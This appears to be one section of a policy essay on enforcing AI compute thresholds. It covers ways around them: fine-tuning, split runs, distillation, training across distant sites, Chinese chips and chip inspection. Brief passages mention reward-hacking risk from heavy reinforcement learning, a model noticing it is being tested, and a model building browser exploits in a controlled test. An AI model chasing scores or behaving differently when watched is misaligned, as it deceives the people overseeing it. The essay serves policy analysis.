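Followers don't have to do this research themselves if they can read the results. This is a problem for Plan A, a proposal for slowing AI down described by the commenter backslashN. The plan would make advances in algorithms public, on the assumption that regulators would be monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. If much smaller clusters are enough, publication also helps unmonitored projects. Another commenter in the same discussion concluded that secret projects were easier than assumed in the plan, and that a pause could not last as long.

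### Ways around a threshold

A developer can also gain an ability without doing most of the training that produced it. The simplest way is to download a model with public weights and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new data. Fine-tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of the original compute. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best downloadable models about four months behind the best closed ones.

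Some users don't need to train a model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a downloadable model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that had not yet reached users. A training threshold would not have affected the person running the test, although a threshold applied to the model's developer might have, if it also covered release.

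A rule that applies only to single training runs above 10^26 FLOP can miss a model that is enlarged and trained again. A developer might train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, add layers to it, and train the larger version with another 4 × 10^25. The total is 1.3 × 10^26, but neither run exceeds 10^26. A regulator can close this gap by adding up all the training in a model's history, provided the records exist. If one company trained the original and another enlarged it, the second may not know how much compute the first used.

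Distillation is harder to count. A developer trains a new "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", and the student picks up much of the teacher's skill at far lower cost. Suppose the teacher uses 100 billion weights for each token, a word or part of a word. Every weight takes about two operations, so a trillion tokens of answers would cost

2 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^23 FLOP

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's answers. Adding the compute used to generate those answers would hardly change the student's total. Adding all of the teacher's training compute would bring the student under the rules, along with every harmless small model that had learned from a few of the teacher's answers. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because compute from other sources makes a model's final training run a less reliable guide to its ability.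 Ansari found that existing rules lack independent checks, and that gap extends to distillation, fine-tuning and split runs.

OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested a narrower kind of limit, based partly on pretraining loss. Developers measure that loss before reinforcement learning begins, and Kaplan objects that the largest gains can come afterwards. According to figures that *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) takes from the post, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a broad ability index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than any of them but scored 137, so a cap on loss would have blocked it before blocking the more capable o3.

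A FLOP threshold that counts all training would include this later stage, and Anthropic's figure of under 10^26 does include it. A cap on pretraining alone could also make models behave worse. Kaplan expects companies would respond with smaller base models and much heavier reinforcement learning, in which a single badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's tests of four recent models, the larger ones misbehaved less. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested.

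Finally, a user can use more compute when running a model, by having it reason at length or make many attempts and keeping the best. With the 100-billion-weight model above, an attempt of 10,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP, and a thousand attempts take 2 × 10^18. One chip from the earlier example could do that in about 83 minutes at its training speed, though generating text usually uses a chip less efficiently. Someone with one very valuable problem can therefore get more out of a model than its training compute suggests.

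Using extra compute at the time of use to solve a million such problems a day would take about 58,000 chips, more than the 10^26 training run. This approach weakens limits on who can reach an ability, but it makes chips more important for anyone who wants to use that ability on a large scale.

### Training spread over distant sites

A threshold is easier to enforce if a large training run has to happen in one large building, but companies no longer need that. In 2023, Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres joined by its own fast network, in a run that Epoch AI estimates took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Google's sites are well known, so this example is little evidence of whether a company could hide a run.

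Training over ordinary internet connections is a more serious concern for inspectors. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps before the sites combine their changes. The company Prime Intellect used a version of it in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 112 H100s on three continents, using about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights trained over the internet in 2026, used about eight times as much compute, which is still only a two-hundredth of 10^26 FLOP.

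The slowdown was modest. INTELLECT-1's chips were busy 96% of the time when all the sites were in the United States and 83% when they spanned continents. At 83%, a run takes about a fifth longer than it would if the chips were always busy. Training across sites also makes learning less efficient, and this loss tends to grow with the number of sites, because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges.

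Training a larger model means sending more data between sites. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, produces 2 terabytes of changes, which take about 27 minutes to send from a site over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. If each training step takes 30 seconds and the sites exchange changes every 500 steps, training pauses for 27 minutes about every four hours, which adds 11% to the training time. Compressing the changes to a quarter of their size cuts the added time to under 3%. The connection is therefore not much of an obstacle, at least for a group that can afford the chips.

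Memory is a tighter limit on very small sites. Twenty sites of 16 H100s, each small enough to escape monitoring under MIRI's draft treaty, could together reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. But 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and training normally needs about 16 bytes per weight, so each site could hold a model of at most 80 billion weights. That is still larger than Covenant-72B, whose training used about half the treaty's FLOP limit.

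Spreading a training run across many sites can hide it from an inspector who looks for big buildings or unusual power use. It doesn't reduce the number of chips, so a complete chip registry would work as well as before. Dispersal is most useful to developers following the leaders, who need few enough chips to hide among ordinary customers. A developer trying to be first would have to scatter tens of thousands of chips.

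### Chinese chips

American chip controls depend on buyers having no better supplier. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If China has the same share of the world's stock of 20 million H100 equivalents, it has around two million, enough for about 60 simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP each. Most of those chips are being used for other work, and no single company holds them all, but China clearly does not need more foreign chips to train a model at the American threshold.

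China's own production of AI chips is growing from a low base. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Some analysts thought the number was several times higher, partly because Huawei had stockpiled processors made by TSMC. Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Each is roughly 80% as fast as an H100, so together they would equal about 480,000 H100s, or 2.4% of the world's stock of AI computing power in May.

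Quality is the harder problem for China, because its factories cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines. Huawei's published plan for 2026 was the Ascend 950, which would perform one quadrillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That equals 8,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in American export law, compared with about 15,800 for Nvidia's H200 and 36,000 for a Blackwell B200. By this measure the new chip would be slower than Huawei's earlier 910C, though it has other improvements. Huawei makes up some of the difference by linking thousands of chips into one system, which uses more electricity for the same work.

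Beijing has sometimes discouraged Chinese companies from buying American chips they were allowed to buy. After the regulator's summons over the H20, Nvidia told investors in November 2025 that it had sold only about $50 million worth of the chip that quarter, and that large orders had not come through because of politics and stronger Chinese competition. Chinese customs officials reportedly turned away H200 chips in January 2026, but later that month the government reportedly approved a first batch for a few large internet companies. The government appears to be rationing imports to protect demand for Chinese chips while letting its leading AI companies have some of what they need.

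It is hard to tell whether the controls have sped up China's own chipmaking. They gave Chinese buyers a strong reason to switch to domestic chips, and the chip designer Cambricon's revenue rose more than fortyfold in the first half of 2025. But China set up its national chip fund in 2014 and Huawei was selling AI chips before the 2022 controls, so some of this growth would have happened anyway. Restrictions on chipmaking machines also limit how many chips Chinese factories can make, and therefore how many buyers can switch.

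Chinese buyers' behaviour suggests that domestic chips are still far from fully replacing American ones. ByteDance rents tens of thousands of Blackwell chips abroad, and smugglers still find buyers in China. Neither would be likely if domestic chips were nearly as good. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites Epoch AI research finding that China is more exposed than the United States to disruption in the chip supply chain. Jensen Huang argues that selling older chips to China keeps the country dependent on American technology. This assumes that Beijing will let companies buy them, and the case of the H20 shows that it may not.

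For now, the controls probably limit how many large projects China can run and how many customers it can serve more than they limit what its best model can do. Ansari warns that the period in which a few companies control chipmaking is ending, and may be over by the time the more ambitious hardware checks could be developed and widely adopted. Any country that wanted to avoid the checks could use a Chinese chip that lacked them.

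### Chips already installed

Every chip sold without a monitoring function makes later enforcement harder. The next table tracks an ability that took 10^26 FLOP in May 2026. It assumes that the world's stock of computing power multiplies by 2.5 each year, the rate at which quarterly additions have grown, and that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a sixth of its level each year. The last column applies Shavit's random inspections.

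| | Chips needed for a 90-day run | World stock (H100 equivalents) | Share of stock | Chips to inspect in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 32,000 | 20 million | 0.16% | 2,000 |
| May 2027 | 5,300 | 50 million | 0.011% | 30,000 |
| May 2028 | 900 | 125 million | 0.0007% | 440,000 |

The inspectors' workload grows fifteenfold a year. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips per inspector each year, it would require about eight inspectors in 2026 and 1,800 in 2028. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, it would still require about 450. This suggests that any rule meant to keep an ability from followers permanently would be hard to enforce. Even this calculation may be too optimistic, since it assumes that every chip in the world keeps records.

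A rule on the first developer is easier to enforce because the leading companies use more compute each year. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data. A regulator can find those companies without sampling, although it may need to examine their total chip use instead of the size of a single training run.

Large-scale use of AI depends on chips most directly, but each chip is also doing more. Stewart reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any other transformative technology has. Epoch AI's upper estimate is that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models. That would be about 100 for each H100 equivalent in the stock of May 2026. At that ratio, a group with 900 chips could run about 90,000 agents, which is plenty for a hacking or fraud campaign,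 but running a hundred million would take about a million chips.
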